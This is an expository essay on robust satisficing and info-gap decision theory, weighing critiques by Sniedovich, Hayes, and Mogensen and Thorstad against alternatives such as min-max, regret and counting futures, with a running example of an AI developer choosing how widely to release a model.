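Suppose u can be anything from 0 to 10 and the best estimate is 1. Policy A keeps the loss within the limit when u is between 0 and 2. Policy B does so when u is between 0.5 and 1.5 or between 3 and 10. B might be a release with automatic monitoring that misses a moderate rise in misuse but catches a large one in time for the developer to restrict access. A policy's robustness is how far u can move from the best estimate in either direction before the loss exceeds the limit, so A's robustness is 1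 and B's is 0.5. Robust satisficing therefore ranks A above B, even though A is acceptable on only 20 percent of the range and B on 80 percent. If u is actually 6, for example, only B keeps the loss within the limit.

B's performance beyond its first failure doesn't affect its robustness. Its robustness would be 0.5 if it failed at every value above 1.5, and would still be 0.5 if it failed only between 1.5 and 1.6 and were acceptable on the other 99 percent of the range.

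Everyday descriptions of robust satisficing tend to hide this. In this example, Schwartz and colleagues' advice to seek a good enough result under the widest range of future conditions would lead to B. Ben-Haim's short-course outline, *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2026), likewise describes the aim as a satisfactory outcome "over the greatest range of uncertainty", which is accurate only if "range" means an unbroken range around the estimate. Sniedovich had already pointed out in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that the info-gap model does not select the decision with the widest range of satisfactory outcomes.

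The charge does not matter in the simplest cases. A local search and a search of the whole range give the same ranking when misuse is the only uncertain quantity and every loss rises with it, as in the developer's choice between broad and limited release. The rankings can differ when an option's acceptable region has a gap in it, as B's does, or when several quantities are uncertain.

#### Ben-Haim's replies

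Ben-Haim answered in 2010 that the analysis is not local, because an info-gap model is a whole family of sets that usually grows without limit. He added that using a best guess doesn't mean assuming it is correct. Neither point helps with A and B. The sets around ũ = 1 do grow to cover everything from 0 to 10 at h = 9, but B's score depends only on the sets up to h = 0.5. *Review 3-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) explains that the search widens only while every point in the set is acceptable.

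Ben-Haim gave his second answer in 2012, in the article directly after *Fooled by Local Robustness* in *Risk Analysis*. He wrote that confidence in an option is warranted only near the analyst's models if its robustness is small, but over a wide area if its robustness is large. On this view, the size of ĥ shows how local a particular result is, and the method itself isn't local.

This is a better reply, and it is correct about what ĥ guarantees. An option with a robustness of 9 in the example would meet the limit at every possible value of u, so the poor quality of the estimate would not matter. The reply also partly answers what Sniedovich calls the "garbage in, garbage out" objection, that a model fed a wild guess can't produce reliable results. The statement "A meets the limit whenever u is within 1 of the guess" is true however bad the guess is. But the guess can't support the further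 conclusion that A is the safer choice.

A's robustness is 1 and B's is 0.5, where 9 would cover the whole range. By Ben-Haim's own standard, an analyst should have little confidence in either policy. The rule still ranks A first, but the analyst can't tell from it that the ranking means little. Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge whether a given robustness is large. But the analyst can do that only by comparing it with how wrong the estimate might be, and the method's main appeal was that nobody had to know this.

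Mark Burgman, an Australian ecologist who recommends info-gap, defended the local question in an argument that appears, with responses, in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (Sniedovich, 2008). He wrote that when somebody has to buy the reserve or build the fence, people want to know how far reality could depart from their model before the result became unacceptable. Sniedovich answered that he knew of no publication in conservation biology that used info-gap only to check a decision already made. The ecologists used it to choose among options under severe uncertainty, and Burgman co-authored a 2006 paper that recommended it as standard practice for computational reserve planning.

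Burgman is right that the question is worth asking, and ĥ gives an exact answer to it. An AI developer that has settled on a limited release could reasonably want to know how much misuse the plan can withstand. But Burgman's argument doesn't show that ĥ is suited to the different task of choosing between A and B.

#### Whether nearby values deserve more weight

Info-gap theory can't officially justify starting at the estimate, ũ, on the grounds that the truth is probably near it. According to Ben-Haim, an info-gap model implies nothing about which values in its sets are more likely, and contains less information than any probability distribution, even a uniform one. Sniedovich replies that an analyst then has no more reason to examine the neighbourhood of ũ than that of any other value.

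In this example, believing that the truth is probably near the estimate isn't enough to justify choosing A. The analyst also needs some idea of how quickly the probability falls with distance from the estimate. Only A is acceptable when u is below 0.5 or between 1.5 and 2, and only B is acceptable when u is from 3 to 10. Everywhere else, both policies are acceptable or neither is, so A is the better bet only if u is more likely to fall in A's two short intervals than anywhere from 3 to 10. If the analyst thinks values become half as likely with each unit of distance from the estimate, A has about a 67 percent chance of being acceptable and B about 56 percent. If likelihood falls by only a quarter with each unit, A's chance is about 43 percent and B's about 64 percent.

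Keith Hayes, a scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, reached a similar view in a 2011 report on methods of uncertainty analysis. He warned that analysts who turned to info-gap to avoid specifying a probability distribution "may be disappointed", because they would still have to say how plausible different parameter values were in order to identify a robust strategy. Sniedovich quotes the passage in *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*.

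Hayes and three colleagues developed the criticism in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), a review of ecological applications. As Sniedovich quotes them, they had four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the localized analysis, arbitrary choices in modelling the errors, and ad hoc notions of plausibility. They thought that appealing to plausibility contradicted the theory's premise. They advised ecologists against using info-gap by default, but didn't tell them to abandon it. They asked future users to explain why it should give useful answers in their case.

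Info-gap robustness is sensitive to the initial estimate. Suppose a second expert, as credible as the first, puts the best estimate at 6. Policy A fails there, so its robustness is 0, while B's is 3. Hayes noted in a 2011 report that many other methods are also sensitive to initial estimates. Hayes also found this sensitivity useful, because when two options switch rank at a low robustness, the analyst learns that present knowledge is too limited for a reliable decision. This works only if analysts try different estimates, as Hayes pointed out.

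#### Counting acceptable futures

The natural alternative is to look at the whole range. Sniedovich says an analyst facing deep uncertainty should examine every possible value, or a sample large enough to represent how much the values vary. One way to do so is to generate many values of u, calculate each policy's loss at each value, and count how often the loss stays within the limit:

score of r = (number of sampled values with G(r,u) ≤ Gc) / (number of sampled values)

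With values spread evenly from 0 to 10, A scores 20 percent and B 80 percent. This method is still satisficing, since it uses Gc in the same way as info-gap and gives no extra credit for results better than Gc. Unlike info-gap, it needs no best estimate, and a gap in a policy's acceptable region lowers the policy's score only in proportion to the gap's width.

Some specialists in deep uncertainty have chosen measures of this kind over info-gap. In 2018, McPhail and colleagues compared robustness measures on three cases, including water supply in Adelaide and flood protection on a hypothetical river modelled on the Rhine. They left out info-gap because they judged that measures based on deviations from an expected future assess robustness only locally, according to a passage that Sniedovich reproduces.

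A count also depends on assumptions. Spreading the sample evenly from 0 to 10 gives 70 percent of the weight to values of u between 3 and 10, exactly as a uniform probability distribution would. The analyst also has to decide where the range ends. If it ended at 3, A would score 67 percent and B 33 percent, and B scores higher than A only when the range ends above 4.

The choice of scale also matters. When u is a multiple of the expected misuse rate, an analyst might reasonably think in doublings and halvings, and sample so that the interval from 1 to 2 gets as much weight as the interval from 4 to 8. Over a range from 0.1 to 10, A then scores 65 percent and B scores 50 percent.

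| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness ĥ from ũ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Robustness ĥ from ũ = 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of 0 to 10, evenly spread | 20% | 80% |
| Share of 0 to 3, evenly spread | 67% | 33% |
| Share of 0.1 to 10, equal weight per doubling | 65% | 50% |

This is an old problem with treating ignorance as equal probability. Ben-Haim cites John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability*, which discusses how the practice can lead to paradox. Ben-Haim's warning applies to counting futures as much as to assigning explicit probabilities.

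The locality objection therefore holds when ĥ is used to rank options that all have low robustness, but not when ĥ is used as a guarantee and robustness is high enough to cover most of what could happen. Counting futures still requires judgment, but about the boundaries and weights rather than the estimate. An analyst choosing between A and B would learn more from all five rows of the table than from any one of them. Together, the rows show that the choice depends on whether values above 3 should be taken seriously, which people can debate using evidence.

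### The shape and scale of the sets

The remaining objection is to how the sets U(h) are defined. With one uncertain quantity, it is fairly clear what it means for u to be within h of the estimate. With two or more, the analyst has to weight the errors against each other, as the developer did with misuse and the cost of holding back, and the choice of weights can change the ranking.

Suppose the developer is unsure about both the misuse rate and how long it will take to detect misuse. Let a be the number of incidents per 100,000 users above the estimate, and let b be the number of extra days detection takes. Policies C and D have the same predicted loss, and each can lose 10 more than predicted before it passes the limit. C's extra loss is 4a + b, so it is very sensitive to the misuse rate. D's is 3a + 3b, so it is moderately sensitive to both.

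In the simplest info-gap model, each error can be as large as h. The worst extra loss is then 5h for C and 6h for D, so C ranks first, with a robustness of 2 against D's 1.67. If a colleague records the delay in hours instead of days and changes nothing else, h = 1 allows for one extra incident and one extra hour, and an hour adds only 1/24 as much to the loss as a day. C's robustness becomes 2.47 and D's becomes 3.2, so D ranks first.

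Changing the shape of the sets can do the same thing. Suppose the two errors are again measured in days but can total at most h, on the reasoning that misuse and detection are unlikely to go badly wrong together. In the worst case for each option, the whole error then falls on the quantity to which that option is more sensitive. C loses up to 4h and D up to 3h, so robustness is 2.5 for C and 3.33 for D.

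| How the sets grow | Policy C | Policy D | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each error up to h, delay in days | 2 | 1.67 | C |
| Each error up to h, delay in hours | 2.47 | 3.2 | D |
| Errors share a total of h, delay in days | 2.5 | 3.33 | D |

Sniedovich gives a climate example with three uncertain quantities: a temperature in degrees Celsius, a concentration in parts per million and an area in square kilometres. He asks how anyone could define the distance between two points in such a space, and finds the info-gap literature's methods for doing so very simplistic.

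McPhail and colleagues raised a cruder version of the objection, that info-gap measures assume uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. Sniedovich, usually a critic of info-gap, defends it on this point. He points out that analysts can rescale the factors as they like and use any nested family of sets that meets some basic conditions. But they have little guidance on how to choose the scaling or the sets.

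Ben-Haim sees the freedom as an advantage. He notes that the uncertain items in an info-gap model can be numbers, vectors, whole functions or even probability distributions, which makes the model a very flexible way to represent what an analyst does and doesn't know. He also says that decisions under severe uncertainty need value judgments, and that the analysis is there to support them. But the question of how large an error in days matches an error of one incident per 100,000 users is mostly factual, because it depends on how good the two forecasts are. An analyst who answers it is making a claim about which errors are plausible.

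Other methods have the same problem. Min-max also requires a set, and a count of acceptable futures depends on the range the analyst gives each quantity. Info-gap requires slightly less information than min-max. Both require the shape of the sets and the relative size of the errors to rank options, but min-max also requires the errors' absolute size. If the developer doubles the allowance for both errors at every horizon, both info-gap robustness figures halve and the ranking of C and D stays the same.

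This charge is correct, but it applies to nearly everyone who works with several uncertain quantities and no probabilities. It does rule out reporting an info-gap robustness figure as if it needed no assumptions about likely errors. A more defensible approach is to find the scale at which the ranking changes. If each unit of h allows for one extra incident and s extra days, C's robustness is 10/(4 + s) and D's is 10/(3 + 3s), so C ranks first whenever s is above 0.5. The developer can then investigate whether its detection forecast is typically off by more than half a day when its misuse forecast is off by one incident per 100,000 users. It might be able to tell from records of earlier releases, even if they are far too sparse to give a probability distribution for either quantity.

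## Can "good enough" be justified without probabilities?

Even a perfect measure of robustness would not explain why anyone should aim for a good enough result instead of the best one. Schwartz and colleagues argue that aiming for good enough is rational when nobody can get the information needed to find the best result.

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of account of decision making. A descriptive account covers how people decide, a normative account covers how they should decide, and a prescriptive account recommends shortcuts for people who lack the time or ability to meet the normative standard. Simon's satisficing was prescriptive, since an ideal reasoner would still maximize. Schwartz and colleagues claim that robust satisficing is normative, and that a person who makes up probabilities to maximize expected utility may be deceiving themselves.

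One of their examples is a person investing for retirement. She could ask which strategy has the highest expected value, or how each one trades risk against reward. Or she could decide that she wants $1 million when she retires and ask which strategy will get her there under the widest range of conditions. They think the last question is the right one when probabilities are unreliable, and may sometimes be the right one even when probabilities are reliable.

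They also appeal to the "principle of the flat maximum". When several options are excellent, uncertainty often makes it impossible to tell which will turn out best, so small differences in expected value mean little. But the options may differ a lot in how well they hold up when things go wrong. For a student who wants to study field biology, a college with three field biologists would still be suitable if one left, but a college with only one would not. This is a good reason to use robustness to choose among options that are about equally good.

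The lack of probabilities is a weaker reason to make robust satisficing the general standard. It rules out maximizing expected value, but min-max doesn't need probabilities either. Schwartz and colleagues call min-max "a kind of cousin" of their rule, and repeat the objection that people sometimes cannot name a worst case. But Sniedovich complains in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that they simply assume people can say what is good enough. A higher target is less robust, so the saver can't tell whether $1 million is a sensible target until she knows how much robustness she would give up for it, and Schwartz and colleagues don't explain how she should balance the two. Ben-Haim plots robustness for many thresholds, which gives her the information. But if she then picks the point she likes best on the curve, she is weighing a higher target against more robustness, not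 treating $1 million as a requirement.

### When the more robust option is also likelier to succeed

Ben-Haim's "proxy theorem" supports the rule more directly. It gives conditions under which the more robust of two options is also the more likely to keep the loss within Gc. When they hold, a decision maker can maximize the probability of success without knowing that probability. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) presents the theorem to systems scientists, with applications to finance and to animals looking for food. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2024) uses it to respond to the problem in its title, that the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint because it often ranked first through errors in its favour.

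The simplest version of the theorem has three main conditions. Only one number, u, is uncertain. The loss moves in only one direction as u rises. And neither the sets U(h) nor the true probability distribution of u depends on which option the decision maker picks. (Both options also need a positive, finite robustness, and the sets have to grow without jumps.)

If the loss rises with u, each option has a highest value of u that it can tolerate, which we can call m(r). An option with a higher m(r) is more robust, because the sets can grow further before they reach it. It is also at least as likely to succeed, because u is at least as likely to fall below a higher number as below a lower one:

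ĥ(r1,Gc) > ĥ(r2,Gc) implies m(r1) > m(r2), which implies P(u ≤ m(r1)) ≥ P(u ≤ m(r2))

This is why broad release was the better bet for staying within a limit of 5.5, as long as the three conditions hold.

In Ben-Haim's foraging example, an animal has one hour left to feed before nightfall. Its present site yields exactly 1 unit of energy an hour. Another site should yield 1.1, but that estimate is unreliable. The animal can move after 0.1 hours, for an expected total of 1.09, or after 0.4 hours, for an expected total of 1.06. Suppose it needs 0.95 to survive the night. It survives if it moves early and the new site yields at least 0.944 an hour, or if it moves late and the new site yields at least 0.917. Moving late is therefore more robust and more likely to save the animal, although moving early has the higher expected total. If the animal needs 1.04 instead, moving early is more robust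 and more likely to save it, so it should move early.

In both examples, the more robust option succeeds in every case where the other does, and in some others, so the probabilities don't matter. The simple version covers little, because it applies only when one option succeeds in every case where the other does.

#### Coherence

Ben-Haim's general version lets the sets and the distribution depend on the option. In place of independence it requires "coherence", which he describes as a weak overlap of information between the sets and the true distribution. For options i and j, two inequalities must hold together:

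P(u ≤ m(i) | i) > P(u ≤ m(j) | j)

m(i) − top of U(h) for i > m(j) − top of U(h) for j, when h equals either option's robustness

The first inequality means that option i is more likely to succeed. The second, after a little algebra, means that option i is more robust. Coherence therefore means that the two rankings agree, which is also the theorem's conclusion. The general theorem is correct, but an analyst who doesn't already know which option is more likely to succeed can't use it to find out.

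Coherence can easily fail. Suppose vetting keeps out some of the people who would misuse the developer's model. Under broad release, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, and under limited release anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Broad release then has a 62.5 percent chance of staying within 5.5, and limited release has a 75 percent chance. But an analyst who uses the same sets for both options gets a robustness of 0.4375 for broad release and 0.25 for limited release, which favours broad release.

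Robustness can also favor the option less likely to succeed, as in a simplified version of one of Ben-Haim's own examples. Suppose a safeguard has strength r, and the loss u is exponentially distributed with mean 1/r. The analyst distrusts strong safeguards because they are unfamiliar, so she considers losses from 0 to rh. If the loss must not exceed 1, a safeguard of strength 1 has a robustness of 1 and a 63 percent chance of success, while a safeguard of strength 2 has a robustness of only 0.5 but an 86 percent chance of success.

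Ben-Haim points out that analysts can often meet the condition that only one number is uncertain by combining several uncertain quantities into one, such as the total return on a portfolio. But the combined quantity often depends on which option is chosen. Policies C and D had extra losses of 4a + b and 3a + 3b, where a and b were errors in the misuse rate and the detection time. Each loss is a single number, but the two have different distributions. If detection is five days late and misuse is as forecast, only C stays within the margin of 10. If misuse exceeds the forecast by 2.6 incidents and detection is on time, only D does. Which policy is the better bet therefore depends on which error is more likely.

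A third version covers distributions that differ between options only by a known transformation. If the analyst knows the mean and standard deviation of u under each option, and the distributions otherwise have the same shape, even an unknown one, then measuring errors in units of standard deviation makes robustness a correct guide to probability. But a developer that knew the mean and standard deviation of misuse under each kind of release would hardly be in deep uncertainty.

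#### How could anyone know?

Ben-Haim acknowledges that the conditions may not hold in practice, and cites a doctoral thesis by Lior Davidovitch showing that any such theorem requires very strict conditions. He argues that competition favors coherent sets even when agents don't know the distribution, because animals and firms whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often. Coherent sets therefore spread by trial and error, even if nobody is aware of the process.

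This is plausible for foraging, where many animals make the same choice every day and those that fail die out. It doesn't help a developer making a decision for the first time, and it is little comfort if failure would be a disaster for everyone. The developer can check the simple version's conditions by asking whether more misuse could ever reduce the loss and whether the kind of release affects how much misuse there is. The kind of release very probably does affect misuse, so the developer can't rely on the theorem to choose between broad and limited release. It could use the theorem to choose between two incident-response plans for the same release, provided that attackers don't know which plan it has.

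### Does robustness bring probabilities in by the back door?

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing mainly in the form that RAND's analysts use. They judge it by argument because the policies it recommends play out over decades, and nobody yet has a record of how well they turned out. The first of their two challenges to it concerns probability.

RAND's analysts sometimes test a policy against many probability distributions, instead of many futures. Philosophers call the set of distributions that the evidence allows a representor, and they often picture it as a committee in which each member holds one distribution. The developer's three analysts, who put the chance of a high misuse rate at 2, 10 and 90 percent, are a committee of this kind. Their expected losses in the first version of the example were:

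| Chance of high misuse | Broad release | Limited release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22 | 24.4 | 40 |
| 10% | 30 | 26 | 40 |
| 90% | 110 | 42 | 40 |

Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. Under Liberal, an option is permissible if at least one member gives it the best expected result, so the developer may choose any of the options. Under MaxMinEU, which is min-max applied to expected losses, the developer chooses the option whose largest expected loss across the members is smallest. It therefore holds back, because the largest expected loss from doing so is 40, compared with 42 and 110 for the other options. Mogensen and Thorstad find both rules unattractive because a single member can determine the result even when most of the others disagree. A policy that most of the committee finds acceptable seems safer.

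But "most" implies counting, and counting gives each member of the set a weight. That looks harmless with three analysts, but with infinitely many distributions, someone has to decide how large one part of the set is compared with another, and a measure of size that adds up to 1 looks very much like a probability. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that such weights can be averaged into a single probability. If the developer thinks each analyst has a one-in-three chance of being right, then its own probability of high misuse is the average of 2, 10 and 90 percent, which is 34 percent. The expected losses are then 54, 30.8 and 40, and the developer can maximize expected value using the precise probability it was supposed to lack.

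Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one member of the committee were right. The philosopher James Joyce defends the view that no member is right, because the evidence is too thin to support any precise number and the correct attitude is the whole imprecise set. On this view, a weight on one part of the set measures how much of the committee supports a policy, not how likely that part is to contain the truth.

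Mogensen and Thorstad see two limits to this reply. First, writers on deep uncertainty usually describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct distribution. Second, most of RAND's analyses count futures, not distributions. Exactly one future will happen, so weights on futures behave like probabilities. Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues acknowledged this in 1972, when they proposed scoring a plan by the share of acceptable outcomes it keeps open. They noted that their score equals expected utility with equal probabilities if every acceptable outcome has a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. Mogensen and Thorstad think this form of the objection is harder to escape.

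Info-gap robustness does avoid this objection, because ĥ measures a distance and doesn't count anything. Schwartz and colleagues make this defence themselves. They point out that we can tell that one college can withstand losing more biologists than another without estimating how likely a biologist is to leave. But if ĥ contains no information about likelihood, a larger ĥ is not a reason to expect success, except where one option succeeds whenever the other does.

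### Why not look for the most robustly optimal option?

The second challenge is that even if robustness matters, it may not be a reason to satisfice. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed a "domain criterion", which picks the option that is best under the largest share of probability distributions. This rule is robust, but it optimizes rather than satisfices. RAND's analysts cite it as an inspiration, but they count the distributions under which a policy does well enough.

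Simon's reason for satisficing doesn't apply to robust rules, because the analyst has all the options laid out together and saves no effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. Mogensen and Thorstad don't rely on the philosopher Michael Slote's argument that people may sometimes take a satisfactory result when they could have a better one without giving anything up. They suggest that being robustly satisfactory could be a necessary condition for choosing an option, and that the analyst could use other grounds to choose among the options that meet it, such as ruling out any option that another beats in every scenario.

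In *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, Sniedovich calls the contrast a "non-issue" because info-gap's rule is itself an optimization problem that maximizes robustness. He says what matters is what people choose to optimize. Mogensen and Thorstad answer this general point by saying that almost any rule, including a simple tally of pros and cons, maximizes something in this shallow sense. Sniedovich's observation doesn't settle their question, which is whether to maximize the share of distributions where an option is best or the share where it is good enough.

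#### The voting argument

They answer it by comparing each distribution in the committee to a voter and each option to a candidate. Starr's criterion is then plurality voting, where each voter backs only the option with the best expected result and the option with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing is approval voting, where each voter backs every option whose expected result is satisfactory.

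A well-known flaw of plurality voting is that similar options can split the vote. In their example, a climate policy that mixes taxes and subsidies beats a tax alone by 60 percent to 40. If someone adds a second mixed policy with a larger subsidy and the 60 percent divide equally between the two, each gets 30 percent and the tax wins with 40. Under approval voting, most people who approve of one mixed policy would presumably approve of the other, so the tax would still lose.

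The formal version of the requirement is Sen's α, named after the economist Amartya Sen. It requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. This matters for policy because analysts can divide options as finely as they like. A developer could list limited release as one option or as ten, depending on how many kinds of vetted user it distinguishes, and this should not affect whether it releases the model to everyone.

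Approval voting meets the condition only if the voters' standard stays fixed when the menu changes. RAND's usual standard is regret, which depends on the best option available. Suppose a developer has seven analysts, and each approves any option whose expected loss is within 3 of the lowest they expect from any option. Four expect a loss of 5 from limited release and 10 from broad release. The other three expect losses of 7 and 2, respectively. Limited release wins four votes to three. The developer then considers a second form of limited release, with an untested safeguard. Two of the first four analysts expect a loss of only 1 from it, and everyone else expects a loss of 12. Those two now withdraw their approval from ordinary limited release, because its expected loss is now 4 above their lowest. Each form of limited release gets two votes, and broad release wins with three.

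With a fixed limit of 5 on the expected loss, ordinary limited release still wins, with four votes to three for broad release and two for the new form. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold in place of regret. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, there would be no regret in the technical sense, but it would still be a catastrophe.

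This is a convincing argument against Starr's rule and against regret, but a much weaker one for satisficing, because any rule that scores each option without reference to the others passes the same test. Min-max passes it, and so does averaging the analysts' expected losses, which gives 5.9 for ordinary limited release, 6.6 for broad release and 8.9 for the new form. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that approval voting may be better than plurality voting and still be worse than some method that uses no threshold, and they regard this as the greatest obstacle to their argument.

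The analogy also doesn't answer the first challenge. Approval voting protects the result against duplicate candidates but not against duplicate voters. If the four analysts who favour limited release all adapted the same model, they arguably deserve one vote between them, and broad release would then win by three to one. The person who builds the analysis decides which probability distributions count as voters, whereas in a real election the law decides who can vote.

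### What a threshold hides

Robustness, like an approval vote, records only whether a loss is acceptable, not how large it is. This defect is mild when the loss rises gradually past the limit but severe when it jumps far above it. Suppose the developer can choose between two monitoring systems, with ũ = 1 and a limit of 5.5 as before. System E loses 5 if misuse is no more than twice the estimate, and 1,000 if it is higher. System F loses 5 if misuse is no more than 1.9 times the estimate, and 6 if it is higher. E has a robustness of 1 and F has a robustness of 0.9, so under robust satisficing the developer installs E.

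Under min-max with a horizon of 1.5, it installs F, because a worst case of 6 is better than one of 1,000. But min-max compares only worst cases. Suppose system J loses 5 up to twice the estimate and 100 beyond that, while system K loses 99 whatever happens. Min-max selects K, although K loses 94 more than J in ordinary conditions and only 1 less in the worst case.

The other two rules avoid both mistakes. E's largest regret is 994, against 1 for F, and J's is 1, against 94 for K. For expected loss, suppose the developer can say only that misuse has a 0.1 to 5 percent chance of exceeding twice the estimate, and at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding 1.9 times the estimate. E's expected loss is then between 6.0 and 54.8, and F's is between 5.0 and 5.1. J's is at most 9.8, against 99 for K. F has a lower expected loss than E, and J than K, under every distribution the developer admits, so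 the choice doesn't require more precise probabilities.

| Rule | E or F? | J or K? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust satisficing, Gc = 5.5 | E | J |
| Min-max, h0 = 1.5 | F | K |
| Smallest maximum regret, h0 = 1.5 | F | J |
| Lowest expected loss under every admitted distribution | F | J |

Vague probabilities are less useful when the distributions disagree, as they did for the developer's three analysts. Regret has its own difficulty with menus. It can also lead to an answer that the other rules rarely give, which is to do some of each. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when either of two actions might be the better one, a planner who minimizes the largest regret always divides people between them. If Ma is the most by which the first action could be better and Mb the most by which the second could, the smallest achievable maximum regret is

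Ma × Mb / (Ma + Mb)

In the second version of the developer's example, with a horizon of 1 and no option of holding back, broad release could be better than limited release by up to 9 and worse by up to 3. If the developer gives three quarters of its users open access and vets the rest, its largest regret is 2.25, compared with 3 if everyone gets open access. This assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users with open access. If one malicious user could do all the damage, dividing the users would achieve very little.

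A satisficer can also repair the rule by limiting how fast the loss may grow as u moves away from 1. The developer chooses the option with the smallest k for which the loss never exceeds 5.5 + k|u − 1|, rather than the one that lets u move furthest before the loss exceeds 5.5. System E needs a k of about 995 and F needs about 0.56, so the developer chooses F. This rule differs from both of the original rules. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs a problem in which a satisficing rule of this type has a single solution, which is not the min-max choice at any horizon. The developer still has to choose the 5.5 in the formula.

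The choice of that number can matter a great deal, and not only where two robustness curves cross. If the three analysts use approval voting, a limit of 23 on the expected loss leads to broad release, which gets the only vote. A limit of 28 leads to limited release. At 35 those two options tie, and at 41 holding back wins because it is the only option all three analysts accept. The model and the evidence are the same in all four cases. Such jumps are hard to justify unless outcomes become much worse once the limit is passed, and a saver who ends up with $990,000 instead of $1 million is only slightly worse off.

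### Who may set the threshold?

An animal that misjudges how much food it needs suffers the consequences itself, but a developer that sets Gc is also deciding how much harm other people should put up with. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection to the race between AI companies in February 2026, when he accused governments of letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (*AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

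*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry should not set risk tolerances alone, because tolerance for risk differs between sectors, institutions and countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. The paper cites a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes proposals for public input, such as panels that represent the different groups affected. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero for how it defined its risk tolerance, after finding no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept.

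Consultation alone would not be enough if the developer still added everyone's losses together, because its own gains could then offset harm to others. Suppose that under broad release the company loses 4u − 6 and the public loses 4u, for the earlier example's total of 8u − 6. Under limited release, the company loses u + 3 and the public loses u. The company can bear a loss of 4.5, and the public, through a regulator, limits its own loss to 4.8.

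| Option | Robustness for the company | Robustness for the public | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 1.625 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Limited release | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

A company that considered only its own limit would release the model broadly. Under the public's limit, limited release does much better. If the developer has to respect both limits, the relevant figure is the lower one in each row, and limited release does better on that comparison. Justifying a single limit on the total would require deciding how much profit makes up for an injury, but using two separate limits does not.

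Setting separate limits for the company and the public still leaves problems. If holding the model back would mean a loss of 5 for the company and 1.5 for the public, the company's limit rules out that option even though the public's loss is well within its own limit. A regulator might reasonably refuse to give a company's finances that much weight. The public is also made up of different groups, and the people most exposed to misuse may have little influence on the regulator.

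Another problem arises when the limit depends on what others do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that many AI organizations now judge "marginal risk", the difference between the risk with their model and the risk at some baseline, and that they use different baselines. Like regret, this standard changes with the alternatives. If the baseline includes rivals' models, one company's dangerous release makes the next company's release look more acceptable, although the people exposed to both are worse off than before.

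## Can robust satisficing be computed and tested against data?

Ben-Haim designed info-gap theory for people who have hardly any data, but many organizations have more. A grocery chain has sales records, and a developer that has released several models knows how far off its earlier misuse forecasts were. For such cases, operations researchers have built a form of robust satisficing that starts from past data but doesn't assume the future will resemble the past.

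### From a worst value to a worst distribution

The new version grew out of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which is min-max applied to probability distributions. The analyst starts with a reference distribution P̂, usually one that gives every past observation equal weight, and considers every distribution P within a distance h0 of it:

choose r to minimize max { expected G(r,u) under P : d(P,P̂) ≤ h0 }

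The distance d is usually the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose misuse in the developer's four earlier releases was 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 times the forecast (these figures are invented too). A future in which all four figures are 0.5 higher is at a distance of 0.5. A future in which the 0.4 becomes 2.4 and the rest stay the same is also at a distance of 0.5, because a quarter of the probability has moved by 2.

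The four figures average 1, so on past data broad release loses 2 on average, limited release 5 and no release 6.5. Each loss is linear in u, so expected loss depends only on average misuse, which the worst distribution within h0 raises by h0. The largest expected losses are 2 + 8h0, 5 + 2h0 and 6.5. Min-max gave the same formulas for a single misuse rate, so the developer again moves from broad to limited release at h0 = 0.5 and chooses no release above h0 = 0.75. If harm rose faster and faster with misuse, the two calculations would give different results, because a few extreme cases would then do more harm than a general rise with the same average.

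### A limit on how fast the loss grows

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, replaced the radius with a target. The analyst fixes a target τ for the expected loss and chooses the option with the smallest k for which

expected G(r,u) under P ≤ τ + k × d(P,P̂) for every distribution P

At a distance of zero, that is, on past data, the option must meet the target. Further away it may miss the target, but by no more than k per unit of distance. Long, Sim and Zhou call k the fragility. The developer applied the same idea to a single misuse rate when choosing between monitoring systems E and F.

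Suppose misuse can't exceed three times the forecast, and τ is 5.5. For both kinds of release, the most demanding distribution puts all the probability on u = 3, a distance of 2 from the data. Broad release would lose 18 there, so its k is (18 − 5.5)/2, or 6.25. Limited release would lose 9, so its k is 1.75.

| Option | Average loss on past data | Loss at u = 3 | Fragility k, τ = 5.5 | Robustness ĥ, Gc = 5.5 |
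|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 2 | 18 | 6.25 | 0.4375 |
| Limited release | 5 | 9 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| No release | 6.5 | 6.5 | none is large enough | 0 |

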